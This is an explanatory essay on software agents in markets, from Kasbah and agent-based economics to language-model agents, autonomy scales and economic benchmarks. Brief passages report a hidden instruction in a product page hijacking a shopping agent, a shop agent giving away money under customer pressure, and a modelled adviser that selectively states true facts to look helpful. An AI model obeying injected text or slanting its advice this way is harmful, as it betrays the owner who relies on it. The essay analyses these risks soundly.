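The two kinds of software did about equally well, with ZIP at 103.0 per cent and the expected-gain program at 102.3, though six experiments are too few to rank them. Calculating expected gains gave no obvious advantage over a few rules for adjusting a margin. Speed may have mattered more than the method. In five of the six experiments, the software could act about once a second and reacted to every new quote. Foresight attributes the software's lead mainly to speed and partly to the artificial design, in which all traders received their orders at the same moment. When Foresight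 released the orders gradually in its own experiments, the software was less clearly ahead.

The economist's model can't represent an advantage in speed, because deciding takes no time in it. Wooldridge and Jennings's definition does cover speed, under reactivity. However, Cartlidge and Cliff found that faster trading agents can reduce efficiency in markets they share with people.

People's beliefs about who they are trading with can also affect market efficiency. Foresight describes 18 sessions run by Jens Grossklags and Carsten Schmidt. Some sessions had only human traders, while in others software traded too, and the people either knew this or did not. Efficiency was higher than in the human-only markets when people knew about the software, and lower when they didn't. The programs used a simple strategy of profiting from price differences, so it is unclear whether the same would hold for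 other software.

### Kasbah, a marketplace of delegated agents

In all these experiments, researchers set the software's limits and kept the results. Kasbah, a marketplace at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Media Laboratory, let ordinary people send out agents to trade for them. *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*, by Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues, describes a six-hour trial in October 1996 with about 200 participants, mostly visitors from industry. Each participant received three objects, such as a mug or a box of chocolates, and 50 units of play money called bits. At the end of the day, they could exchange 70 bits for a bottle of wine.

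To sell a mug, a visitor went to a kiosk and created an agent with a desired price, a lowest acceptable price and one of three strategies. All agents had to finish by five o'clock. An "anxious" agent lowered its price at a steady rate, a "greedy" one held out until near the end, and a "cool-headed" one was in between. If $p_0$ is the desired price, $p_{min}$ the lowest acceptable one and $T$ the time available, one can write the asking price at time $t$ as

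$$p(t) = p_0 - (p_0 - p_{min}) \left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^k$$

where $k$ is 1 for the anxious agent, 2 for the cool-headed one and 3 for the greedy one. With a desired price of 60 bits and a minimum of 30, the three would be asking about 45, 53 and 56 bits halfway through the day. Buying agents raised their offers in the same way.

The agents negotiated with only two kinds of message, a request for another agent's current price and a binding offer, which the recipient accepted or refused. A selling agent first found the buyer willing to pay the most and asked for its price. It then offered to sell at that price or its own asking price, whichever was higher. After a sale, both owners received a pager message and went to exchange the goods.

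This protocol relied on agents answering honestly. Suppose a seller is asking 40 bits for a mug and a buyer is willing to pay 50. When the seller asks what the buyer will pay, the buyer truthfully answers 50, and the mug sells for 50. If the buyer had answered 30, the seller would have offered the mug at 40, and the buyer could have accepted and saved 10 bits. Kasbah's designers could assume veracity because they had written all the agents themselves.

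Chavez and colleagues also distinguish passive behaviour, answering other agents' offers, from pro-active behaviour, looking for deals. They wanted both because a market of agents that only wait for offers would produce no sales. Kaplan's Sniper, a program that won a trading contest at the Santa Fe Institute, was nearly this passive. It watched silently until other traders had brought the best bid and asking price close together, then took the deal. Foresight points out that when every trader is a Sniper, nothing happens until time has almost run out.

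Kasbah's agents had the four properties only in a modest form. They took initiative only when the marketplace prompted each of them in turn to look for a deal. They answered offers promptly, but their prices depended only on time, not on how many others were selling mugs. They communicated in a very small language. Their autonomy was the most substantial of the four, because they could commit their owners to a sale without asking first.

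Chavez and colleagues deliberately combined wide authority with simple behaviour. They had simplified the design after early tests suggested that people were uncomfortable delegating a sale to an agent whose behaviour was complex and hard to predict. They suspected that what users would accept might limit the intelligence of such agents more than the technology would. Some visitors checked their agents' behaviour by creating three to sell the same object, one with each strategy. That check works when price follows a fixed curve, but it would reveal much less about an agent that adapts to the market.

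The Trading Agent Competition, which the computer scientist Michael Wellman founded in 2000, set harder tasks and involved no human traders. In the original game, each program acted as a travel agent and assembled flights, a hotel and ground transport from several suppliers for a client. The program had to plan these purchases together, because a flight is of little use without a hotel room. Later contests covered supply chains, online advertising and market design.

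### Simulated households

Economists also use software agents as stand-ins for people. In agent-based computational economics, which the economist Leigh Tesfatsion did much to establish, a researcher programs many households, firms or traders, lets them interact, and observes what the whole economy does. The researcher doesn't have to assume that supply and demand will balance. According to Rennard's *Artificiality in Social Sciences* (2006), one aim that Robert Axelrod and Tesfatsion set out for such models is to explain why regularities emerge.

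Rennard's main example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation in American cities. Simulated residents of two colours live on a grid, and a resident with six to eight neighbours moves if fewer than three share its colour. The residents could all be satisfied in mixed neighbourhoods, yet a slight disturbance almost always leads to segregated ones. As with the random traders, the overall pattern doesn't reveal what the individuals want.

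Rennard treats the four properties in Wooldridge and Jennings's 1995 definition as the core of an agent in this kind of model. Schelling's residents don't fit the definition well, since they have no language and do nothing as long as their neighbours suit them. In *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation*, Gao, Lan and colleagues (2023) also require simulated agents to have the four properties, and add that they should be imperfectly rational, as people are.

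That addition would make no sense for a program like a Kasbah agent. If shoppers tend to overspend just after payday, a simulated shopper should too, but a program that shops for someone should not. People judge the simulation by how closely it resembles real behaviour and the market agent by how well it serves its owner. A simulated household's money also belongs to nobody, so a bad decision harms no one unless a government or firm relies on the results.

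*EconAgent* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2023) used the language model GPT-3.5 to simulate 100 American households over 20 years. Each household had a name, an age and a job. Every month, a prompt gave the model the household's expected wage, taxes, savings and previous spending, along with current prices and interest rates. The model returned two numbers between 0 and 1, for the household's willingness to work and the share of its money it would spend. The prompts also included recent exchanges as a memory, and once a quarter the model was prompted to reflect on how the economy had changed.

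Ordinary equations determined the rest. If $D$ is the total demand for goods and $G$ the stock available, the imbalance is

$$\varphi = \frac{D - G}{\max(D, G)}$$

and the price moves in the direction of the imbalance by a random amount of up to 10 per cent of its size. If households want 120 units and only 100 are available, the imbalance is one sixth, so the price rises by at most 1.7 per cent. Wages adjust in a similar way, but half as fast.

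After the third year, inflation stayed between −5 and 5 per cent, but it sometimes exceeded 20 per cent in simulations that used older, rule-based models of households. Unemployment was mostly between 2 and 12 per cent. Li and colleagues' method was the only one they compared that reproduced two well-known regularities. Wages rose more slowly when unemployment was high, with a correlation of −0.62, and output grew more slowly when unemployment was rising, with a correlation of −0.92. Without the detailed description of each household's situation, the economy became implausibly stable.

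These results are weaker evidence about real households than they may appear. The simulation contained no firms, so nobody could lose a job. A household counted as "unemployed" if it had chosen not to work that month, although the next prompt described it as having become unemployed. The model's training data also very probably included economics texts that describe both regularities, so the model may have been applying textbook knowledge instead of behaving as a household would. The same problem affects a test in which Li and colleagues added a sentence about the COVID-19 emergency of March 2020 and saw unemployment jump, because GPT-3.5's training data probably covered that too.

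The results also don't show that a language model would manage a real household's money well. The simulated households decided only when prompted, and had only two decisions to make. They couldn't look for a better job, compare shops or bargain over a price, and a market agent needs that kind of initiative and negotiation.

### Machina economicus

In *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence*, Parkes and Wellman (2015) considered software that makes economic decisions itself. They described AI research as an attempt to build a synthetic *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory, and called the result *machina economicus*. Such a machine would be an agent in the computing sense that also chooses rationally.

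They suggested that economists' theories of market design might prove more relevant to machines than to people. The theories assume participants who know what they want and work out the best way to get it. People often do neither, but engineers can try to build programs that come closer to this ideal.

In *The unintended consequences of rationality*, an interview for Harvard's engineering school, Parkes gave the example of the revelation principle, which lets designers concentrate on markets where participants do best by reporting their preferences truthfully. A simple case is an auction with secret bids in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth $10 to a buyer. If the highest rival bid is $7, a truthful bid of $10 wins the item for $7, while a bid of $6 loses it. If the highest rival bid is $11, a bid of $12 wins the item but leaves the buyer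 $1 worse off. A lie can therefore cost the buyer money but, unlike in Kasbah, never saves any. People may not see this and bid too low, whereas a program can be relied on to bid the value its owner gave it.

Parkes said that such mechanisms were rare in human societies but that internet advertising already worked this way. Advertisers tell a search engine their goals and budgets, and its algorithms run their campaigns.

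A software agent still needs information about what its owner wants. Parkes described software that would help a person buy a house by showing two at a time and asking which the person preferred, until it had enough data to search the market. It could also infer preferences from a person's everyday choices, a method economists call revealed preference. But this assumes the choices are rational, so the software might treat a person's mistakes as preferences.

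Parkes did not expect machines to be perfectly rational either. Researchers had only recently all but solved a two-player version of poker, after decades of work, and many real problems are too complex for anyone to find the best answer. A trader also has to reason about other traders that are reasoning about it. *Machina economicus* might therefore need economic theories of its own to describe how it falls short of perfect rationality.

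Even a machine that achieves rationality can cause trouble. In Parkes's example, a self-driving car told to reach the city as quickly as possible might run red lights after weighing the time saved against the chance of getting caught. Its decision would fit the economist's model perfectly, because that model takes preferences as given.

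## Language-model agents tested against the four properties, 2023 to 2026

Parkes described machines that work out the best action from stated preferences. For most agents developers have built since 2023, the owner instead writes a goal in ordinary English, and a language model generates the steps. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, traces the change to models that could reason and write code well enough for developers to chain them together in systems such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI.

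The 1995 definition came back into use with language-model agents, as did the confusion over the word "agent" that had prompted it. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found the word used for everything from programs that answer a single prompt to customer support systems that work through many steps. They included the four properties in a list of about twenty definitions and wrote that some current agents realise what Wooldridge and Jennings had imagined.

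### An old idea under a new name

Botti complains that "agentic AI" and "multiagentic" are new labels for intelligent agents and multi-agent systems. IBM, for example, describes agentic AI as a framework and agents as its building blocks, and illustrates this with a home energy system that coordinates separate agents for the thermostat, lights and appliances. Botti replies that this is a multi-agent system, which researchers have studied for decades. Developers who don't know that research may spend years on problems others have already solved, such as how to divide tasks among several programs.

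The history of replanning partly supports Botti. Paglieri and colleagues studied how often a language model should make a new plan, a question Kinny and Georgeff had asked about agents in 1991. But the answer from Paglieri's team was partly new, because planning too often hurt performance even when it took no time.

Botti accepts that language models have added the ability to break almost any instruction into steps, whereas older belief-desire-intention programs could use only the plans in their libraries. Botti doesn't discuss a disadvantage of the change, which is that language models lack the explicit data structures where engineers could look up an older program's beliefs and intentions. The 1995 definition still applies to the new systems because it never specified how a system comes to have the four properties, but the older designs carry over less well.

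Botti also reads the definition loosely enough to count a thermostat as an agent. Testing language-model agents against a strict reading of each property is more informative.

### The ability to act alone and the permission to do so

An autonomous agent operates without direct intervention, which could describe what a system is able to do or what its owner lets it do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and treats this as a choice independent of capability. A very capable agent therefore has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a program that can use only a calculator has a lot if it runs unsupervised all day.

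Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that users give the same product different degrees of permission. Claude Code, a programming agent, requires the user to approve each action unless the user turns this off. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for people who had used it 750 times. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent, apparently because they had switched from approving each step to watching for problems. The same software is therefore autonomous for one user and not for another, which makes autonomy a property of a particular deployment.

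The median turn, during which Claude Code worked independently from start to stop, lasted about 45 seconds. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Because this growth was steady and didn't jump when new models came out, Anthropic concludes that models could already handle more autonomy than they had in practice.

Across the company's other customers, a person seemed to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of the agents' actions. The figure was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for complex ones. People may supervise hard tasks less because they don't want to approve hundreds of steps, or because experienced users bring the hard tasks. All three percentages are probably too high, since the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. They are also nearly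 a year old, and about half of the actions were in software engineering, where mistakes are unusually easy to catch.

The 1995 wording also requires some control over one's actions and internal state, and language-model agents do worse on this requirement. A language-model agent can decline a request, but much of its internal state is text, and whatever it reads becomes part of that text. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a product description with a hidden instruction to buy the product, which could trick a shopping agent into buying it. Castelfranchi's double filter was meant to prevent this. An agent that may mistake a seller's text for its owner's order has weak control over its own state, even if it can run unattended for a long time.

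### Responding in time when something has to wake the system

A language model does nothing between requests, so on its own it is what Jennings and Wooldridge called a functional system, like a compiler. It becomes part of a reactive system only if other software runs it when something changes. A language-model agent can still meet the definition, because the definition applies to the whole system, including the software that runs the model. The Ventilator Manager also ran its rules only when a new set of measurements arrived.

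Developers now have several ways to start a model. *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, a guide to programming agents, lists tools that run on a schedule, in a loop or in the background, and others that work continuously through a queue of tasks. Anthropic found customers using agents for "heartbeat" checks, in which the agent runs at intervals to see whether a system is working properly. These checks scored 8.0 for autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10, among the highest of any use.

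Whether such a system responds in time depends on the interval. Suppose an agent wakes every $T$ minutes and needs $d$ minutes to decide what to do. If changes happen at random moments, the delay before it acts is

$$\frac{T}{2} + d \ \text{ on average, and at most } \ T + d$$

The agent checks for events every 30 minutes and takes two minutes to decide, so it responds after 17 minutes on average and 32 at worst. This is fast enough to restock cola but far too slow to trade shares. Waking the agent whenever an email arrives removes the wait for the next check, but only for events that someone has chosen as triggers.

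Long tasks cause a further delay. An agent in the middle of a 45-minute turn sees only what its tools return. If a supplier withdraws an offer in the fifth minute and the agent doesn't check it again, the agent won't find out until its order fails. The ability to keep working towards a goal can therefore make an agent less reactive. Wooldridge considered balancing goal-directed and reactive behaviour an open problem in 1999.

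In an appendix, Mitchell and colleagues explain reactivity as the time an agent takes to complete its actions, and contrast a chatbot that answers almost immediately with one that reasons for several minutes. Wooldridge and Jennings define reactivity differently, as perceiving the environment and responding in good time to changes in it. A chatbot could answer every question instantly and still miss a price change because nobody had asked about it.

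### Initiative on an assigned goal

Mitchell and colleagues describe a pro-active agent as one that pursues a goal the user has not directly specified. Their example is a system that monitors a refrigerator and buys whatever is running out without its owner's knowledge. For pro-activeness, the 1995 definition requires only that an agent take the initiative in pursuing a goal, which someone else may have chosen.

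The refrigerator example doesn't really need the stricter wording. Somebody gave that system the goal of keeping the refrigerator full, but nobody specified today's order of milk. An assigned goal can leave a lot of room for initiative or hardly any. "Order thirty cans when the count drops below ten" leaves none, while "run this shop at a profit" leaves almost everything to the agent. Pursuing an assigned goal over many steps should therefore count as initiative if the agent must work out the steps and when to take them. In Castelfranchi's terms, this is executive autonomy without motivational autonomy.

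The best-known measure of how far agents can take an assigned goal comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR rates a task by how long it takes a person, and defines a model's time horizon as the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. If the chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer, one can write it as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

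where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the horizon, and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls off. For example, if $\beta$ is 1, a model with a horizon of 40 hours would complete 80 per cent of ten-hour tasks. The horizon is a measure of difficulty, and the model itself may finish much faster than a person would.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives time horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for its successor, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November 2026 the time horizon was about a working week for models such as GPT-6 Astra and was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

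The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. Cotra's 12-hour estimate had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. This changed the doubling times by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

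METR decides in advance which tasks are worth doing and how to check the results, so the time horizon mostly measures skill and persistence. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also covers work that depends more on judgment. In one test, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

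Agents can thus take the initiative in how to reach a goal, but there is less evidence that they are good at choosing which goals to pursue. In a shop, this is the difference between arranging the supply of a new drink and deciding whether to stock it. But designing evaluations is specialised work, and a model that does it badly might still be good at deciding which drinks to stock.

### Message languages and plain English

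In the 1990s, researchers tried to give agents from different makers a common language. According to Botti, an American project that began around 1990 concluded that agents need to agree on a format for writing down knowledge, a vocabulary with fixed meanings, and a language for messages. The project's message language was KQML, and a standards body later produced another, FIPA-ACL. Both languages drew on the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, who had studied how people do things by speaking, such as making a promise.

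Suppose a wholesaler's program offers a shop's program forty cans for $20. The format determines how the quantity and price are written, the vocabulary determines whether $20 is for one can or all forty, and the message language identifies the message as an offer. The shop's program can use the message only if its makers have adopted all three.

A language-model agent can email a wholesaler that has not adopted any agent communication language. This is a large practical gain in social ability, because the agent can deal with anyone who reads the language it writes in. But without a label marking the type of message, the recipient has to infer it. "We could do forty cans for $20" might be a binding offer or an opening remark. Kasbah's agents avoided this ambiguity by using a separate kind of message for binding offers.

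Botti considers plain English good enough for prototypes, but expects developers to need structured messages again as systems grow, to prevent misunderstandings and shorten exchanges. Botti cites the recent example of Agora, a communication protocol that Wooldridge helped to write for networks of language models.

Botti also welcomes Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI assistants to external systems. Unlike KQML, the protocol standardises how an agent acts on its environment. A tool normally runs whenever the agent calls it, so it does its work for free, as an object does in Wooldridge's slogan. Such a tool has no interests of its own to negotiate over.

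Many systems that combine several language-model agents don't involve negotiation either. Lee and colleagues describe a programming team in which one agent plans, one writes the code and one reviews it. These agents exchange many messages, but they share a goal, so their designer can assume benevolence. Wooldridge's stricter sense of social ability applies to agents that deal with outsiders. The office shopkeeper that sold tungsten cubes at a loss communicated well but was bad at refusing requests.

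### Levels of autonomy

Since the properties come in degrees, several researchers have replaced the yes-or-no test with a scale. Mitchell and colleagues classify systems by how much of the program's operation the model controls:

| Level | What the model controls | What people control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | nothing in the program's flow | everything |
| Router | when a function runs | how each function works |
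| Tool call | how a function runs | what functions the program performs |
| Multi-step agent | which functions run, when and how | which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | everything, by writing and running new code | nothing |

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop agents of the last kind. Errors compound over many steps, and people tend to trust a usually reliable system even when it is wrong. At the first four levels, developers choose the code that an agent can run, so they can, for instance, block it from contacting third parties. An agent that writes its own code may create security breaches that its developers didn't foresee. Mitchell and colleagues found no clear benefit to weigh against these risks. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the mistake only by checking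 other warning systems.

The missile example supports human checks on catastrophic decisions, but it doesn't support this dividing line, since the danger had nothing to do with computers writing their own code. The line is also hard to apply, because programming agents routinely write and run new code, often with a user watching. In their text, Mitchell and colleagues object to code "beyond predefined constraints", which is narrower than the position in their table and easier to defend. A shop agent with a fixed set of tools, even one that could empty the owner's bank account, is only a multi-step agent on this scale.

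Feng and colleagues base their levels of autonomy on the user's role instead. The user is an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer, in order of increasing agent autonomy. The agent needs an approver only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. An observer can read the agent's logs and shut it down, but can't redirect it.

Feng and colleagues agree that the highest level's risks may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but they defend two exceptions. Some information may be so complex that a user's interventions would make the result worse, and an agent in a closed environment, such as a simulation, can't harm anything outside it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) are stricter. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, they consider full autonomy undesirable unless the agent's effects are wholly contained, its behaviour is reliably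 aligned with what people want, and its capabilities are very limited.

The disagreement is therefore fairly small. The exception for closed simulations does not cover an agent that spends real money. The exception for complex information might cover trading too intricate for a person to follow, but a person would also be slow to notice a mistake in such trading.

A higher level doesn't always mean a higher risk. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to start earning money on its own is about as risky as one that needs no approval. Users may also stop reading what they approve.

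One proposed test of autonomy gives an agent a task with no help, then adds user involvement until the agent succeeds. The test is meant to separate autonomy from capability, but it doesn't fully do so. An agent may fail the first round because its designers made it wait for approval or because it isn't good enough at the task, and it could receive the same autonomy level in either case.

### Profiles with four dimensions

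Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate agents on four scales, each from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. Goal complexity rises from a single goal that the agent pursues directly to many subgoals that it must balance and put in order, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle. They rated four systems:

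| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The two language models in the table are long out of date, but the comparison shows why a single scale isn't enough. AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy, yet AlphaGo can affect only a game. Waymo's car is less general than Claude but more dangerous when it makes a mistake. An agent's profile also changes when developers add tools or memory to its model, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest reassessing agents regularly for each deployment.

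The scheme fits markets less well. It divides environments into simulated ones, ones that an agent can affect only through people, and physical ones. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention an AI system that executes trades worth millions of dollars, but its environment doesn't clearly fit any of the three, because the money is real, the system trades without a human intermediary, and it handles no physical objects.

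The four dimensions also leave out social ability. Two purchasing agents could have identical profiles even if one negotiates well and the other accepts every first offer. Adding a fifth scale for social ability would make sense for market agents.

### Whether trading programs form a society

Lee and colleagues count a population of agents as a society only if the agents have their own objectives, share rules, act autonomously, and keep interacting in large numbers over time. They argue that trading programs on financial exchanges lack autonomy because the programs "rigidly execute pre-programmed strategies." The programs seem to meet most of the conditions, since they pursue profits for different firms, follow strict rules and operate at scale, but on this view they form a society of the firms that operate them, not of agents.

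Under the 1995 definition, autonomy depends on whether anyone intervenes while a program operates, not on who devised its strategy. A program that trades within milliseconds is autonomous, because no person could intervene in a single trade, and it is certainly reactive. If it only follows fixed rules, it is more likely to fail on initiative. It may also fail on social ability, since it sends its bids to an exchange and has no way to ask another trader for anything.

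Lee and colleagues' idea of autonomy is closer to a stricter test from Russell and Norvig, by which an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own percepts and learning. Many recent authors have adopted this test, according to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026). Among trading programs, Gode and Sunder's random traders learn nothing, Cliff's ZIP traders learn only a profit margin, and Wright and Wellman used learning to find whole strategies. Lee and colleagues' argument therefore applies well to the random traders but badly to a program that learns its own strategy.

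They also write that any collective pattern among trading programs results from human design choices. This is true, but it proves little. Designers don't always foresee such patterns, as Das and colleagues found when people and software shared an auction. A language model's behaviour also results from design choices, since people choose its training and write its instructions. If that were enough to disqualify a population of agents, no software could form a society.

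The more useful part of their argument concerns where decisions are mainly made, which they allow can be in the agent even if a user sets its goal. A firm that chose a fixed strategy for its program can explain the program's trades, but a firm whose language model picks the strategy each day may know only that it told the model to make a profit.

Some such traders may already exist. Anthropic's data include agents that trade cryptocurrency for profit, with an average autonomy score of 7.7 out of 10, but the company can't tell whether the trades were real. Similarly, Lee and colleagues can't tell from public posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, how much the agents decide for themselves what to write and how much their users tell them.

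## AI agents as buyers, sellers and advisers, 2024 to 2026

When software only gives advice, the user clearly still decides what to buy, but the advice can change that decision. Most economic models treat AI as a technology that lowers someone's costs or supplies them with information. Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, proposed modelling it instead as an economic agent, much like a human consultant.

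### Accurate advice that is worth nothing

In their model, chance first settles the state of the world, $\omega$. For a shopper, this might be the features of the products on sale. The adviser knows something about $\omega$ that the user doesn't. The two exchange messages, which make up a transcript $\tau$, and the user then takes an action $a$. With a single user, the payoffs are

$$\text{user: } u(a,\omega) - c(\tau) \qquad\qquad \text{adviser: } v(\tau,\omega)$$

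where $c(\tau)$ is what the conversation costs the user. The adviser's payoff doesn't include $a$. A human consultant may want a project to succeed because success looks good on a résumé, but this adviser's payoff is final once the conversation ends. Immorlica and colleagues chose this form because developers typically evaluate chatbots on whether their answers are correct, relevant and apparently helpful, and not on what happens to the user afterwards.

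Their numerical example has two products. Product A is worth 0 to the user. Product B has two features, each equally likely to be good or bad, and is worth 2 if both are good and −1 otherwise. Without advice, B is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 2 + \tfrac{3}{4} \times (-1) = -\tfrac{1}{4}$$

on average, so the user buys A.

The adviser knows both features, can mention only one, and never lies. Its payoff is how much that fact seems to improve the user's decision. Mentioning a good feature makes B look worth $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times (-1) = \tfrac{1}{2}$, so the adviser's payoff is ½. Mentioning a bad feature has a payoff of zero, because the user would have bought A anyway. The adviser therefore mentions a good feature whenever there is one, in three of the four equally likely cases.

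Both features are good in only one of those three cases. A user who understands how the adviser works learns only that the features aren't both bad, and B is then worth

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 2 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times (-1) = 0$$

which is no better than A. A trusting user, who expects to gain ½ from buying B, also ends up with 0 on average. If the conversation costs anything, both users would have done better without it.

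The advice is worthless because of what the adviser is rewarded for, not because it can describe only one feature. If the adviser mentioned a bad feature whenever there was one, hearing about a good feature would mean that both were good. The user would then buy B exactly when they should and gain ½ on average. Even an adviser that always described the first feature would be worth ¼. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that judging satisfaction after the purchase might avoid the problem, though developers would then have to find out how purchases turned out.

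Immorlica and colleagues call the adviser's agency "limited" because the adviser controls only its messages, while the user takes, or can veto, every action that affects the user's payoff. In terms of the 1995 properties, the adviser can communicate but has no autonomy in the market. The model also covers software that places orders itself, as long as the user can veto them. But the example suggests that a veto protects the user only weakly, since the user has to judge the proposal on facts the adviser selected.

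Advice can also be worth having even if it leads to more mistakes. In another of their examples, a user must choose between two styles of email. The right one is worth 5 and the wrong one −10. Careful thought always finds the right style but subtracts 4 from the payoff, leaving 1. Using an AI's suggestion subtracts only 1 and is right nine times in ten, for an average payoff of 2.5. The user therefore does better on average by following the suggestion, despite sending the wrong email one time in ten.

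AI assistance that saves effort can even hurt the person who receives it. Immorlica and colleagues describe a professor whose strong recommendation letters persuade employers partly because they take effort to write. When AI cuts the effort of writing a strong letter from 4 to 1, such letters become less convincing. Employers hire after one strong letter in six instead of two in three, and the professor's expected payoff falls from 4/3 to 1/3. Sellers who use AI to write attentive personal replies to customers might be hurt in the same way.

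### Autonomy as a constraint

An adviser becomes a buyer when its user lets it spend money. Yang and Zhai (2025), in *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, treat an agent's decision as an optimisation problem with constraints, of which autonomy is one. They distinguish autonomy as a capability, meaning the knowledge and experience to decide well with little oversight, from autonomy as a right, meaning the authority to allocate resources and carry out decisions. Their principle concerns the right. If $A$ is the set of everything the agent could do and $A_p$ is the part that its owner permits, one can write their point as

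$$\max_{a \in A_p} u(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A} u(a)$$

If the cheapest wholesaler wants payment in advance and an AI agent's owner forbids that, the agent has to buy from a more expensive one. Yang and Zhai conclude that owners must balance the quality of decisions against safety, and that an owner who hands over a decision implicitly accepts responsibility for it.

This differs from autonomy in the 1995 sense. A program that may only reorder cola has very little autonomy in Yang and Zhai's sense, but it can be autonomous in the 1995 sense if nobody intervenes when it orders. Conversely, a shopping agent with unlimited authority has little control over its own actions if a hidden instruction on a seller's page can redirect it.

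The inequality also assumes that the agent finds the best permitted action and that $u$ measures what the owner wants. If the agent makes mistakes or gives in to pressure, the owner may be better off permitting fewer actions. Anthropic's shopkeeper would have lost less money on tungsten cubes if it had been unable to give discounts.

### Learning to buy, schedule and set prices

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three simulated business tasks. The latest version, from February 2026, covers eight models released between May 2024 and November 2025. Each agent works for 100 rounds, with tools for looking up past results, taking an action and keeping notes. It has to discover the most important facts by trial and error.

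In the procurement task, the agent has a budget and a list of deals on equipment for workers. It knows the prices but not how effective each product is. The products fall into $k$ categories, and a purchase supports this many workers:

$$f = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \Big( \sum_{j \in A_i} e_j z_j \Big)^{1/k}$$

Here $A_i$ is the set of products in category $i$, $z_j$ is the quantity of product $j$ and $e_j$ is its hidden effectiveness. If there are two categories with totals of 4 and 9, the purchase supports $\sqrt{36} = 6$ workers. If the agent spends everything on one category, the purchase supports no workers. After each affordable proposal the agent learns only the value of $f$.

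In the scheduling task, the agent assigns workers to jobs without knowing which jobs the workers prefer or which workers suit each job. After each attempt, it learns of one or more mismatches, meaning a worker and a job that would both be better off with each other than with their current matches. In the pricing task, the agent sets prices for up to ten products while customers' sensitivity to price changes steadily or in cycles. Its score is its profit over the last 50 rounds as a share of the maximum possible.

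These are some of the scores at the hardest level, where 100 is perfect and a random schedule scores about 0:

| Model | Procurement | Scheduling | Pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.0 | 3.2 | 46.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.6 | 36.3 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 33.6 | 10.9 | 66.8 |
| GPT-5 | 75.6 | 90.5 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6 | 86.1 | 71.9 |

Newer models generally did better. Scores rose by about 41 points a year in procurement and 50 in scheduling, but by only 18 in pricing. Much of the difference between models in scheduling came from how well they learned from mistakes. High-scoring models rarely repeated a mismatch already reported to them.

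Pricing was harder because the market kept changing. Even with a single product, GPT-5 mostly tried prices close to its current one and adapted poorly. Gemini 3 Pro Preview worked out the pattern of changes and anticipated it in 10 of 12 runs. Its notes contained estimates of the "drift rate", but GPT-5's seldom did.

All three tasks require autonomy and pro-activeness, since nobody intervenes and the agent has to design its own experiments. Only pricing requires reactivity, and the low scores there reflect weak reactivity. But it doesn't test whether an agent responds in time, because the market pauses until the agent sets its prices. None of the tasks involves dealing with another party.

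A pricing score of 72 means the agent missed 28 per cent of the available profit. Fish and colleagues point out that a business with thin margins might need scores above 90 or 95 for such an agent to be worth using. But every model they tested is now at least a year old, and the best one had already nearly reached the maximum score on the procurement test.

### Choices without a right answer

Fish and colleagues also gave 16 models "litmus tests", in which two aims conflict and the model isn't told how to weigh them. They measured which aim each model tended to favour, how consistent its choices were (reliability), and how well it did when given a single clear aim (competence).

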